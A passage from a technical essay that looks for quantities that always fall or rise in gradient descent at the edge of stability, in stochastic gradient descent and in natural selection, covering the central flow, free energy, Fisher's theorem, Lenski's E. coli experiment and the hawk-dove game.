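Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six kinds of network, each with two loss functions. When gradient descent and the central flow started from the same parameters, the distance between them generally stayed small, while the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow grew large. The central flow also predicted the average training loss and the size of the oscillations. These are strong results for a theory that isn't fitted to the training run, but the networks and datasets were small because the central flow takes a lot of compute to simulate.

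The central flow was less accurate at larger learning rates, after large spikes in the gradient, and in networks whose activation functions have kinks. It was also less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. Very large learning rates sometimes made the real run diverge partway through training, but the central flow never diverged. Training therefore tends to recover from a disturbance through self-stabilization, but this can fail.

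### How much of this is proved

The loss provably falls along the central flow. The claim that gradient descent follows this flow rests on experiments and an argument that the central flow paper itself describes as nonrigorous.

The 2023 work by Damian and colleagues comes closest to proving the second claim. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026), Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to a constrained path plus a predictable oscillation. The loss obeys a descent lemma along the constrained path. But the theorem assumes that only one direction is at the threshold and that the shape of the loss meets several conditions, and it covers a limited number of steps.

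Berthier derives the central flow for any number of directions by splitting the loss into a steep valley and a weak slope, of relative size $\varepsilon$, along the valley floor. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the motion separates into parts with different speeds. The parameters switch sides of the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the cycle takes about 100 steps and the drift about 10,000. In the limit, the drift is the central flow. The method matches terms of equal size without bounding the remainder, and Berthier calls each result a "conjecture with strong supporting evidence". He must also assume that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, and he notes that this fails in some artificial examples.

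Two rival models keep track of the oscillation instead of averaging over the whole cycle. Rod Flow treats consecutive positions as the two ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and length. Regis and Chewi prove that it has the correct threshold on a bowl and settles to a steady oscillation on a quartic function like the one above. Those are theorems about the model, and its agreement with real networks is an experimental finding. The other model comes from Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*. Its centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends, its direction turns towards the most curved one, and the size of its oscillation obeys

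$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x.$$

In these equations, the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ without being constrained to, because the oscillation grows when the sharpness exceeds this threshold and then pushes the sharpness back down. Marion reports that Edge Flow reproduces the spikes in loss that occur when a Vision Transformer first reaches the edge of stability, whereas the central flow smooths them out. He presents his derivation as intuitive and says that it would not apply to a simple bowl-shaped loss.

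Edge Flow also shows what the central flow's falling loss depends on. At the centre of its oscillation, the loss changes at a rate of about

$$-\|\nabla L\|^2 - \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S.$$

When gradient flow would raise the sharpness, $\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ is negative, so the second term is positive. A large enough burst of oscillation can then outweigh the first term and make the loss rise even at the centre. This doesn't happen in the central flow, because its $\sigma^2$ is an average over the bursts and is never large enough to make the loss rise. Its guarantee therefore applies on the slowest of Berthier's timescales, and the loss averaged over a shorter time may still rise.

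A later paper relates the two approaches. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both flows from a function of two consecutive positions,

$$A(w,w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{\|w-w'\|^2}{2\eta}.$$

Its stationary points are exactly the states where gradient descent stops and the pairs of states between which it alternates forever. They show that the central flow is Rod Flow averaged over the cycle in sharpness. They also correct an error in the original Rod Flow, which Marion had criticized for missing the self-stabilization when training first reaches the edge of stability. However, $A$ is not a Lyapunov function for the corrected version, because Rod Flow moves its midpoint downhill on $A$ and its half-length uphill, so $A$ can rise or fall.

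### Noise from random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the gradient with an estimate from a random batch. The estimate is right on average but wrong on any given step. Suppose the error has variance $s^2$ on the bowl $L = \tfrac12Sx^2$. From the exact bottom, the next step raises the expected loss by $\tfrac12S\eta^2s^2$. Over a long run with $\eta S$ below 2, the average loss settles at

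$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2\,(2-\eta S)},$$

which is roughly $\eta s^2/4$ for small learning rates. A smaller learning rate lowers this floor without removing it.

No function of the parameters can decrease on every step if noise can move them from one state to another and back. But we can treat the distribution of parameters across many runs as the state. On the bowl, this distribution converges, although each run keeps moving.

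Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, looked for a function of the distribution that always falls. They approximated SGD by a continuous-time equation with random noise and assumed that the distribution $\rho$ has a unique steady state $\rho_{ss}$. For batches of size $b$, the learning rate and batch size set a temperature, $T = \eta/(2b)$, and the steady state defines a potential, $\Phi = -T\log\rho_{ss}$. They proved that the free energy

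$$F(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\Phi] - T\,H(\rho)$$

falls until the distribution reaches the steady state. The first term is the average potential, and the entropy $H(\rho)$ measures how spread out the distribution is.

Up to a constant, $F$ is $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\rho$ from $\rho_{ss}$, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. This divergence never rises in any process whose next state depends only on its present one, provided that $\rho_{ss}$ is a steady state. It is therefore not very surprising that such a function exists, and as with Conley's theorem, the useful information is what the function contains.

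Chaudhari and Soatto proved that $\Phi$ is the loss, up to scale, only when the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and everywhere. A bowl with two directions shows why. If $L = \tfrac12(px^2+qy^2)$ and the noise has constant strengths $d_x$ and $d_y$ along the two axes, then

$$\Phi = \tfrac12\left(\frac{p\,x^2}{d_x} + \frac{q\,y^2}{d_y}\right).$$

The potential $\Phi$ has its minimum in the same place as the loss, but making the noise four times as strong in one direction makes the potential four times as flat in that direction. In more complex cases, the minima of $\Phi$ and the loss can be in different places. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image-classifying networks and found that nearly all of it lay in 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions, so SGD on those networks has a potential other than the loss.

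### Does SGD go round in circles?

The 2017 paper also claims that the likeliest paths of SGD are closed loops. Part of the average motion, called $j$, may not descend $\Phi$. It moves the parameters without changing the free energy. The paper assumes that $j$ has zero divergence, so that it neither concentrates nor spreads out the runs, and concludes that the paths close.

The argument has gaps. Uneven noise need not produce circulation. In the two-direction bowl above, $j$ is zero because the noise is aligned with the curvature. In more than two dimensions, a motion with zero divergence can also wander forever without forming a closed loop. The paper's worked example of a limit cycle uses a force with a rotational part, which cannot be the gradient of any loss. The example shows that noisy systems can circulate, but not that SGD on a fixed loss does so in the same way.

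In their experiment, they trained a small fully connected network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. After discarding the first 1,000 passes, they found slow periodic components in the movement of the weights and correlations between weights at widely separated times. According to their analysis, simple Brownian motion around a minimum would not have produced these. But slow drift along nearly flat directions could also produce long correlations, so the result suggests closed loops but does not establish them.

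Their assumption of a steady state is also restrictive. It fails for the logistic loss on separable data, where the weights grow without bound unless one penalizes or confines them. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, also point out that continuous-time equations of this kind have no instability at curvature $2/\eta$. With full batches, the noise vanishes and the equations reduce to gradient flow, which Cohen and colleagues found approximates gradient descent poorly at the edge of stability. The free-energy theorem is therefore best read as a result about small learning rates.

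### The edge of stability with random batches

Under SGD, the sharpness of the full loss stops rising before it reaches $2/\eta$, and it stops earlier with smaller batches. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding noise to the self-stabilization cycle. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which descent on the loss pushes the sharpness up, and $\beta$ the squared length of the sharpness gradient (leaving out its component along the oscillation). For the sharpness to stay level, the oscillation must have an average squared size of $2\alpha/\beta$. Noise adds to the oscillation at every step, so the valley has to shrink it by the same amount, which requires a sharpness below $2/\eta$. Balancing the two gives a gap of

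$$\Delta S = \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the most curved direction. This variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch should about double the gap. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR10. They also prove that SGD stays close to their predicted motion, under assumptions like those of the 2023 theorem plus a limit on the noise. The formula itself relies on a further approximation that treats the oscillation and the sharpness as independent.

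Batches also differ in curvature, and this alone can make training unstable. Suppose that half of all batches have the loss $\tfrac12\cdot20x^2$ and half have $\tfrac12\cdot340x^2$, with a learning rate of 0.01. Both losses have their minimum at $x=0$, so the gradient noise there is zero. The average curvature is 180, which is below the threshold of 200, so full-batch gradient descent converges to zero. SGD multiplies $x$ by 0.8 or −2.4 at random. One step of each nearly doubles the size of $x$, so SGD diverges. Schmid and Murray's equations include this effect. For quadratic losses like these, the spread of the parameters grows when $\eta$ times the average squared curvature exceeds twice the average curvature.

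Full-batch sharpness is thus the wrong quantity to compare with $2/\eta$. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano propose batch sharpness, the typical curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient. They find that batch sharpness settles at $2/\eta$ under SGD, and prove that training is locally unstable when it exceeds $2/\eta$ by more than a small margin. A fluctuating loss is not enough to diagnose the condition, because stochastic training can make the loss oscillate for other reasons (*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2026).

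Schmid and Murray come nearest to naming a function that SGD descends in this regime. They follow the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the parameters over many runs, and find that the mean moves downhill on an effective loss,

$$L_{\text{eff}}(m) = L(m) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\left[C\,H(m)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the full loss. The extra term penalizes curvature in the directions in which the runs spread out. Finite steps also give the mean a little inertia, as if it had mass $\eta/2$. If $C$ stayed constant, the quantity that always falls would therefore be the effective loss plus a kinetic energy, $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|dm/dt\|^2$, just as total energy falls for the ball in the valley. But $C$ changes during training, which changes the effective loss and can raise it. The equations predicted the learning curves of small networks better than gradient flow did, and failed where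 the distribution of parameters was far from a bell curve.

The quantity that falls, and the strength of the case for it, therefore depend on how one trains:

| Training | Quantity that falls | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Full batches, sharpness below $2/\eta$ | The loss | Proved by the descent lemma |
| Full batches at the edge of stability | The loss along the central flow | Proved for the flow; its match to gradient descent rests on experiments, formal derivations and a theorem for one oscillating direction |
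| Random batches, small learning rate | The free energy of the distribution of parameters | Proved for a continuous-time approximation with a unique steady state |
| Random batches at the edge of stability | The effective loss plus kinetic energy, if the covariance stays constant | Follows from approximate equations, in which the covariance does change |

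## Selection with constant fitness, in theory and in Lenski's bacteria

Selection most resembles gradient flow when each type's fitness is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the rest of the population or the surroundings. The negative of mean fitness is then a Lyapunov function, and the proof is as short as the one for gradient flow on a fixed loss.

### Mean fitness rises at the rate of the variance

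If the $f_i$ are constant, mean fitness changes only because the shares change. The replicator equation then gives

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i x_i f_i\,(f_i-\bar f) = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f) \ge 0.$$

The third step subtracts $\bar f\sum_i x_i(f_i-\bar f)$, which is zero because the deviations from the mean, weighted by $x_i$, sum to zero. So mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. It stops rising only when all types still present are equally fit, and then the shares stop changing too.

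The equation also has an exact solution, which Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, use to compare selection with optimization algorithms:

$$x_i(t) = \frac{x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{f_j t}}.$$

The fittest type present at the start grows faster than all the others and takes over. For two types whose fitnesses differ by $s$, *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) gives the rate of change of the fitter type's share $x$ as $dx/dt = s\,x(1-x)$, which is the logistic equation again. With an advantage of 1% per generation, a type takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

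The target set is therefore a population of only the fittest type, and the basin of attraction is every mixture that contains that type. Killing 99.9% of the fittest type only delays the outcome, but killing all of it prevents the outcome permanently, because the equation has no mutation to bring the type back. A pure population of any other type is also at rest, but adding even a trace of a fitter type drives it away from that state, so it acts like a saddle. If two types tie for the highest fitness, every mixture of those two is at rest, and selection does not undo a push from one mixture to another, just as gradient flow did not undo a push along the line of minima $a+b=1$.

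In species with separate generations, selection moves in finite steps. If $f_i$ is now the average number of offspring a type leaves, its share becomes $x_i f_i/\bar f$ in the next generation, and mean fitness rises by $\operatorname{Var}(f)/\bar f$. For example, suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and half leaves three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation the shares are a quarter and three quarters, so mean fitness is 2.5, a rise of 0.5. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) concludes that the rise equals the variance only when fitness means instantaneous growth rate, not number of offspring. As long as each type's fitness is constant, mean fitness never falls, however strong selection is, whereas gradient descent overshoots if its steps are too large.

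### Fisher's narrower claim

The equation above resembles a famous claim by Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics. In 1930 he published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection: the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Many readers took him to mean the total change in mean fitness, and on that reading the theorem fails for most populations, because fitnesses rarely stay constant. When they change, the product rule adds a second term:

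$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \operatorname{Var}(f) + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{df_i}{dt}.$$

George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the first term. Baez recounts in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) that Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards later developed this reading. According to *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009), Fisher attributed changes in the frequencies of the hereditary particles to selection, while holding their average effects on fitness fixed. He attributed any change in those effects to the environment. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes this as measuring fitness in a frame of reference fixed at the population's initial state.

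Price's reading makes the theorem true much more widely, but the theorem no longer gives a Lyapunov function. Suppose crowding lowers every type's growth rate by the same amount, just enough to keep the population at a constant size. The mean growth rate then stays at zero, although the first term is positive as long as the types differ. A Lyapunov function has to track the total change, and the first term is only part of it. Ewens, who accepted Price's interpretation, concluded that the theorem lacked the biological substance Fisher had claimed for it.

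### Steepest ascent with another measure of distance

Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of its velocity. Selection with constant fitness raises mean fitness in the same way if one measures the length of a change in the shares differently. For a population whose shares change at rates $v_i$, define the squared speed as

$$\|v\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{x_i}.$$

Biologists call this the Shahshahani metric, after the mathematician Siavash Shahshahani, and statisticians call it the Fisher information metric. It gives changes in rare types more weight. With two types, an increase in one type's share of the population from 1% to 2% covers several times the distance of an increase from 50% to 51%.

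The rates $v_i$ must add up to zero because the shares $x_i$ always add up to one. Maximizing $\sum_i f_i v_i$ under this constraint and at a fixed speed gives the direction that raises mean fitness fastest, $v_i \propto x_i(f_i - c)$ for some constant $c$. The rates add up to zero only if $c = \bar f$. The replicator equation, $v_i = x_i(f_i-\bar f)$, has this form, so selection is steepest ascent of mean fitness under this metric. Substituting the equation into the definition of speed gives a squared speed of exactly $\operatorname{Var}(f)$.

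Ordinary steepest ascent would change the shares differently from selection. Suppose three types have shares of 98%, 1% and 1% and fitnesses of 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Under ordinary ascent, a type's share would grow only if its fitness exceeded the unweighted average of the three, 1.1, so the second type's share would stay the same. Under selection the second type grows, because its fitness exceeds the population mean of 1.003. Ordinary ascent could also create members of a type that had none, which selection can't do because a type's growth is proportional to its existing share, $x_i$.

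The result needs some caution. Away from its rest points, any smooth flow with a strict Lyapunov function is steepest descent under some metric, so the existence of one proves little. The Shahshahani metric is informative because it is simple and does not depend on the fitnesses. Baez also proves that the squared speed equals the variance even when fitnesses depend on the whole population. But he notes that almost any equations for growing populations fit this form, if one divides each population's growth by its size. His conclusion is that variance in fitness causes change, though not necessarily progress. (Some optimization algorithms use the same geometry under the name of the natural gradient.)

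### One gene with two versions

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene. Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, called A and a. An organism is then AA, Aa or aa, and let these have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8. If $p$ is the frequency of A and mating is random, the three kinds make up $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$ of the population. Mean fitness is

$$\bar w = 0.9p^2 + 2p(1-p) + 0.8(1-p)^2 = 0.8 + 0.4p - 0.3p^2.$$

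A copy of A has a partner of the same kind with probability $p$, so its average fitness is $0.9p + (1-p) = 1-0.1p$. For a copy of a, the average is $p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8+0.2p$. The replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(0.2-0.3p).$$

The frequency of A rises when $p$ is below 2/3 and falls when it is above. The slope of mean fitness, $0.4-0.6p$, is exactly twice the last bracket, so

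$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\,(0.2-0.3p)^2 \ge 0.$$

If a population starts with both alleles, the frequency of A settles at 2/3 and mean fitness at about 0.933. Mean fitness rises from 0.837 if A starts at 10%, and from 0.917 if A starts at 90%. A population with only A stays at 0.9, and one with only the other allele stays at 0.8, but adding a few copies of the missing allele moves either one to the same equilibrium. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) states the general theorem that mean fitness increases over time in a large, randomly mating population where each pair of alleles has a constant fitness.

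The fittest type, Aa, never takes over, because half the offspring of two Aa parents are AA or aa. A breeder could assemble a population of only Aa, with a mean fitness of 1. After one round of random mating, the mean would fall to 0.925, and selection would then raise it to 0.933. So mean fitness is a Lyapunov function here only if random mating has already set the proportions of AA, Aa and aa.

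The example also shows why the word "genetic" in Fisher's theorem matters. At the resting point, mean fitness has stopped rising even though the organisms still differ in fitness, with a variance of about 0.0044. The theorem uses only the additive genetic variance, the part predicted by giving each copy of an allele a fixed effect and adding the effects. This part is zero at $p = 2/3$, where A and a do equally well on average. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* states the theorem in terms of this variance for an infinite population without mutation, and notes that such assumptions generally do not hold.

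An allele's fitness depends on how common the allele is, even though the fitness of each genotype does not. Mean fitness still rises because when A and a are paired, they are in the same organism and so get the same payoff. In games between types, the two players can get different payoffs.

### Recombination, mutation and chance

When fitness depends on more than one gene, sexual reproduction can lower mean fitness even if the fitness of every combination is constant. Patrick Moran proved this in 1964 with a model of two genes. A simpler case shows how. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes, AB and ab have fitness 1, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have fitness 0.9. Start with half AB and half ab. Half of all random matings pair AB with ab, and if the genes are on different chromosomes, half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next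 generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.975. Selection didn't contribute to the drop, because every organism in the first generation was equally fit.

If the genes' effects on fitness simply add up, reshuffling leaves the mean unchanged. If some genes work especially well together, mating can lower the mean by breaking up those combinations. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that in asexual species the whole genome passes to the offspring more or less intact, so selection can act on combinations as if they were single genes. In sexual species the effects can go beyond a temporary fall in mean fitness. Around 1980, Ethan Akin and Alan Hastings showed that models with two genes and constant fitnesses can cycle for ever without settling on any state.

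Mutation has a similar effect in asexual species. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses an equation due to Price to split each generation's change in mean fitness into a part from selection and a part from mutation. The first is never negative, but the second can be. Suppose a population consists entirely of its fittest type, whose advantage over a second type is $s = 0.01$, and that a fraction $\mu = 0.0001$ mutates into the second type each generation. Then

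$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,x(1-x) - \mu x,$$

and the share of the fitter type falls to $1-\mu/s$, or 99%. Mean fitness falls by $\mu$ on the way. If $\mu$ were larger than $s$, the fitter type would disappear. The 2026 paper remarks that a rise is guaranteed only when mutation rates are very low, but its proof covers a rate of zero, and in this example any positive rate lowers mean fitness from a pure start.

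A decreasing function still exists if every type can mutate into every other, directly or through intermediates. When each type's share is weighted by its reproductive value, which is how many descendants it eventually leaves relative to other types, the weighted shares change like the probabilities of a random process with a steady state. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from that steady state always falls, as it did for the distribution of parameters under stochastic gradient descent. This function depends on the mutation rates as well as fitness.

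Chance matters most in small populations. In a standard model, also due to Moran, one individual reproduces at each step with probability proportional to its fitness, and a randomly chosen one dies. Otwinowski and LaMont note that a single mutant with a 1% advantage has about a 99% chance of dying out. A harmful mutation also sometimes spreads to everyone. So the state has to be the distribution over many populations, as with noisy gradient descent.

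Yoh Iwasa showed in 1988 that this distribution has a quantity that always rises, which he called free fitness. Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh (2005) worked out the version in which mutations are so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears. A population of $N$ individuals then nearly always consists of a single type and occasionally jumps to another. In Moran's model, a jump from type $j$ to type $i$ is more likely than the reverse jump by a factor of $(f_i/f_j)^{N-1}$. If mutations between any two types are equally common in both directions, the long-run probability $P_i$ of finding the population on type $i$ is therefore proportional to $f_i^{\,N-1}$, and the quantity that rises until the probabilities reach these values is

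$$\sum_i P_i \log f_i + \frac{H(P)}{N-1},$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the distribution. This has the same form as the free energy that Chaudhari and Soatto found for stochastic gradient descent, with its sign reversed. The logarithm of fitness replaces the potential, and $1/(N-1)$ replaces the temperature.

If two types differ in fitness by 1%, populations of 1,000 are about 20,000 times as likely to be on the fitter type as on the other. Populations of 100 are only 2.7 times as likely, so if they all start on the fitter type, about 27% will eventually be on the worse one. As this happens, their average fitness falls while free fitness rises. The entropy term also favours fitness levels shared by many types. If one best type competes with 1,000 types that are each 1% less fit, a population of 100 is on the best type only about 0.3% of the time.

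### Twelve populations in flasks

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. His experiment nearly meets the conditions of the simple theory. The bacteria reproduce by dividing, so mating does not reshuffle their genes, and each population reaches about 500 million cells every day, so chance has little effect on a type once it is common. However, mutation keeps adding new types.

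Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that researchers transfer 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium every day. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out, and then stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete a population against its own ancestors. The populations have passed 75,000 generations.

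To measure fitness, the researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain and let them compete in the usual medium. A genetic marker with no effect on fitness makes one competitor form red colonies and the other white ones, so the researchers can count both before and after the competition. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. For example, if the evolved cells multiply 170-fold while the ancestor multiplies 30-fold, the relative fitness is $\log 170/\log 30$, or about 1.51. Wiser and Lenski (2015) explain in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* that the method gets less precise as the gap widens, because the loser becomes too rare to count well.

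Michael Wiser and colleagues reported in 2013 that fitness had kept rising for 50,000 generations, ever more slowly. They fitted two curves to its average. One was a hyperbola that levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other was a power law with no upper limit,

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.095},$$

where $t$ is the number of generations. The power law fitted better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves on new data, with more than 1,100 competitions between nine of the populations and a strain from generation 40,000. They left out the other three because the standard assay no longer worked on them.

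| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations gained in both periods. The hyperbola clearly failed, and the power law somewhat underestimated the total gain. These data don't rule out a much higher ceiling, and Lenski and colleagues say only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time". If the power law holds, fitness would reach twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, nearly 120 years from the start. The logarithm of fitness would grow as the logarithm of time, without limit, like the weights of a classifier trained on separable data.

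The model that Wiser and colleagues built to explain the curve includes two main effects. Beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fitter, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of these mutations are lost. For *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024), Couce, Limdi and colleagues disabled genes one by one in bacteria from across 50,000 generations. The proportion of harmful mutations changed little, while strongly beneficial ones became rarer.

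### Lineages that coexist

If fitness were constant, the fittest lineage in each flask would replace the rest. Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced DNA from all twelve populations every 500 generations up to generation 60,000, and found that lineages coexisted for long periods in most of them. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* puts their count at nine of the twelve populations, each with two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

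Competition between evenly matched lineages does not easily explain this long coexistence. Two lineages with constant fitnesses can both stay between 1% and 99% of the population for 10,000 generations only if their fitnesses differ by less than about 0.1%. Yet both of these lineages kept acquiring mutations that spread within them, and a lasting advantage for either would have eliminated the other. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, a reanalysis of the sequencing data, also finds the coexistence hard to explain this way and considers ecological interactions the likely cause.

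The best-known pair, L and S, is named for the large and small colonies the bacteria form. L grows faster on glucose, while S survives better after the glucose has gone and feeds on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Each lineage has an advantage when it is rare, because a few S cells among many L cells have plenty of acetate to share, and a few L cells among many S cells have little competition for glucose. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that L and S have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations without any third strain replacing them both.

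Lenski had designed the experiment to avoid this. He used a single limiting sugar, glucose, so that there would be few separate niches, and kept its concentration low so that waste products would stay dilute. But he could control only what went into the flask each morning. The bacteria then use up the glucose and release waste, so each cell's surroundings depend on which other cells are there.

The medium contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it in the presence of oxygen. After cells in one population evolved the ability to do so, a minority without it survived beside them for over 10,000 generations before dying out. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) studied how one kind came to feed on substances released by the other in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. Lenski's group restarted 20 populations from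 each of two earlier samples, and the minority did not die out in any of them. Lenski suspects that a change in water quality or a mistake in the laboratory caused the original extinction.

Frequency dependence seems to have begun well before lineages specialized in this way. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, used mutants from earlier work. Each was the ancestral strain with one or two of five beneficial mutations common in the first few thousand generations. They started competitions with the mutant at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In about 80% of the pairs of strains, the mutant's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the mutant spread. In at least two pairs, the advantage became a disadvantage, so the two strains could coexist.

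Part of the explanation is that fast growers use up the glucose sooner. Suppose the ancestor grows at a rate of 1 per hour and a mutant at 1.1, and the glucose runs out after the majority has multiplied a hundredfold. If the ancestor is in the majority, growth lasts $\log 100$, or 4.6 hours, and the logarithm of the mutant's ratio to the ancestor rises by $0.1 \times 4.6 = 0.46$. If the mutant is in the majority, growth lasts only 4.2 hours and the rise is 0.42. Ascensao and colleagues expect some effect of this kind wherever organisms exhaust a shared resource, unless something else offsets it. The effect can shrink an advantage but never reverse it, so the two pairs that could coexist must also have interacted in some other way.

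Lenski considers these effects small compared with the total gain over the ancestor, so he usually ignores them when he interprets the long-term rise in competitive fitness. But *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each is grown on its own. Selection therefore did not increase the number of bacteria in the flask.

Selection also acts on each mutant's advantage over its current competitors, which no longer include the ancestor. Successive advantages add up to a lasting rise in fitness only if fitness is transitive, meaning that if strain B outcompetes the ancestor and strain C outcompetes B, then C also outcompetes the ancestor by the margin expected from those two advantages. An earlier test, with 21 samples from one population, found no significant departures from transitivity, but Ascensao and colleagues found clear ones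 in several combinations of their strains.

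## Selection when fitness depends on the other types present

In Lenski's flasks, the L and S lineages coexisted because each did better when it was rare. Under such frequency-dependent selection, the term $\sum_i x_i\,df_i/dt$ in the rate of change of mean fitness is no longer zero and can outweigh the variance, so mean fitness can fall even as the population settles into a stable mixture. The population may also never settle. Only this failure to settle, not a fall in mean fitness, can count against calling selection an optimizing system.

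### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the best-known example in 1973. Animals meet in random pairs and contest a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that lowers its fitness by 4. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so they average −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize and the dove gets nothing. Two doves win equally often without injury, so they average 1. These payoffs add to a baseline fitness that is the same for every animal.

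If hawks make up a share $h$ of the population, a hawk's average payoff is $-h + 2(1-h) = 2-3h$ and a dove's is $1-h$. The replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)(1-2h).$$

Hawks therefore increase when they are below half of the population and decrease when they are above half. A population that starts with 1% hawks ends with 50%, and its mean payoff, $1-2h^2$, falls from almost 1 to 0.5. The type with the higher payoff spreads throughout, but each additional hawk lowers the payoffs of all the other animals.

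When hawks make up 10% of the population, for example, the variance in payoff raises the mean payoff by 0.058 per unit of time, and the change in the payoffs themselves lowers it by 0.086. Price reads Fisher's theorem as describing only the first effect.

A small change to the game shows that the shares can converge in the same way whether mean fitness rises or falls. If we add 2 to every payoff that an animal earns against a hawk, hawks and doves gain equally, so the difference between their payoffs stays the same and the shares change exactly as before. But two animals of the same type now get 1 each and two animals of different types get 2 each, so the mean payoff is $1+2h(1-h)$, which rises from 1 to 1.5.

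The altered game has the same form as the two-allele gene, in which partners always get the same payoff. One can convert any two-strategy game into this form.

### Distance from the equilibrium

The half-and-half mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, meaning that rare alternatives cannot invade it. For a population, the condition is that for every other mixture $x$ near the stable one, $\hat x$,

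$$\sum_i \hat x_i f_i(x) > \sum_i x_i f_i(x).$$

In words, a small group with the ESS proportions would do better than the population around it. The function that falls is the relative entropy of the ESS to the current population, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(x) = \sum_i \hat x_i \log\frac{\hat x_i}{x_i}.$$

Only the $x_i$ change, and the replicator equation gives the growth rate of each as $f_i-\bar f$. So

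$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\sum_i \hat x_i\,(f_i - \bar f) = -\left[\sum_i \hat x_i f_i - \sum_i x_i f_i\right].$$

The definition of an ESS requires the bracket to be positive, so $D$ falls exactly where the definition holds. Marc Harper proved in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) that a mixture of all the types is an ESS if and only if $D$ is a Lyapunov function near it. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) traces this result to earlier work by Ethan Akin and by Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund. According to *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020), the result also holds near an ESS when selection happens in separate generations.

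For hawks and doves, $D = -\tfrac12\log[4h(1-h)]$, and it changes at the rate $-\tfrac12(1-2h)^2$. $D$ is about 1.6 when hawks make up 1% of the population and zero when they make up 50%. It is infinite when either type is missing, so the basin of attraction is every population that contains both. Selection in this game therefore satisfies Flint's definition, even though it halves the mean payoff.

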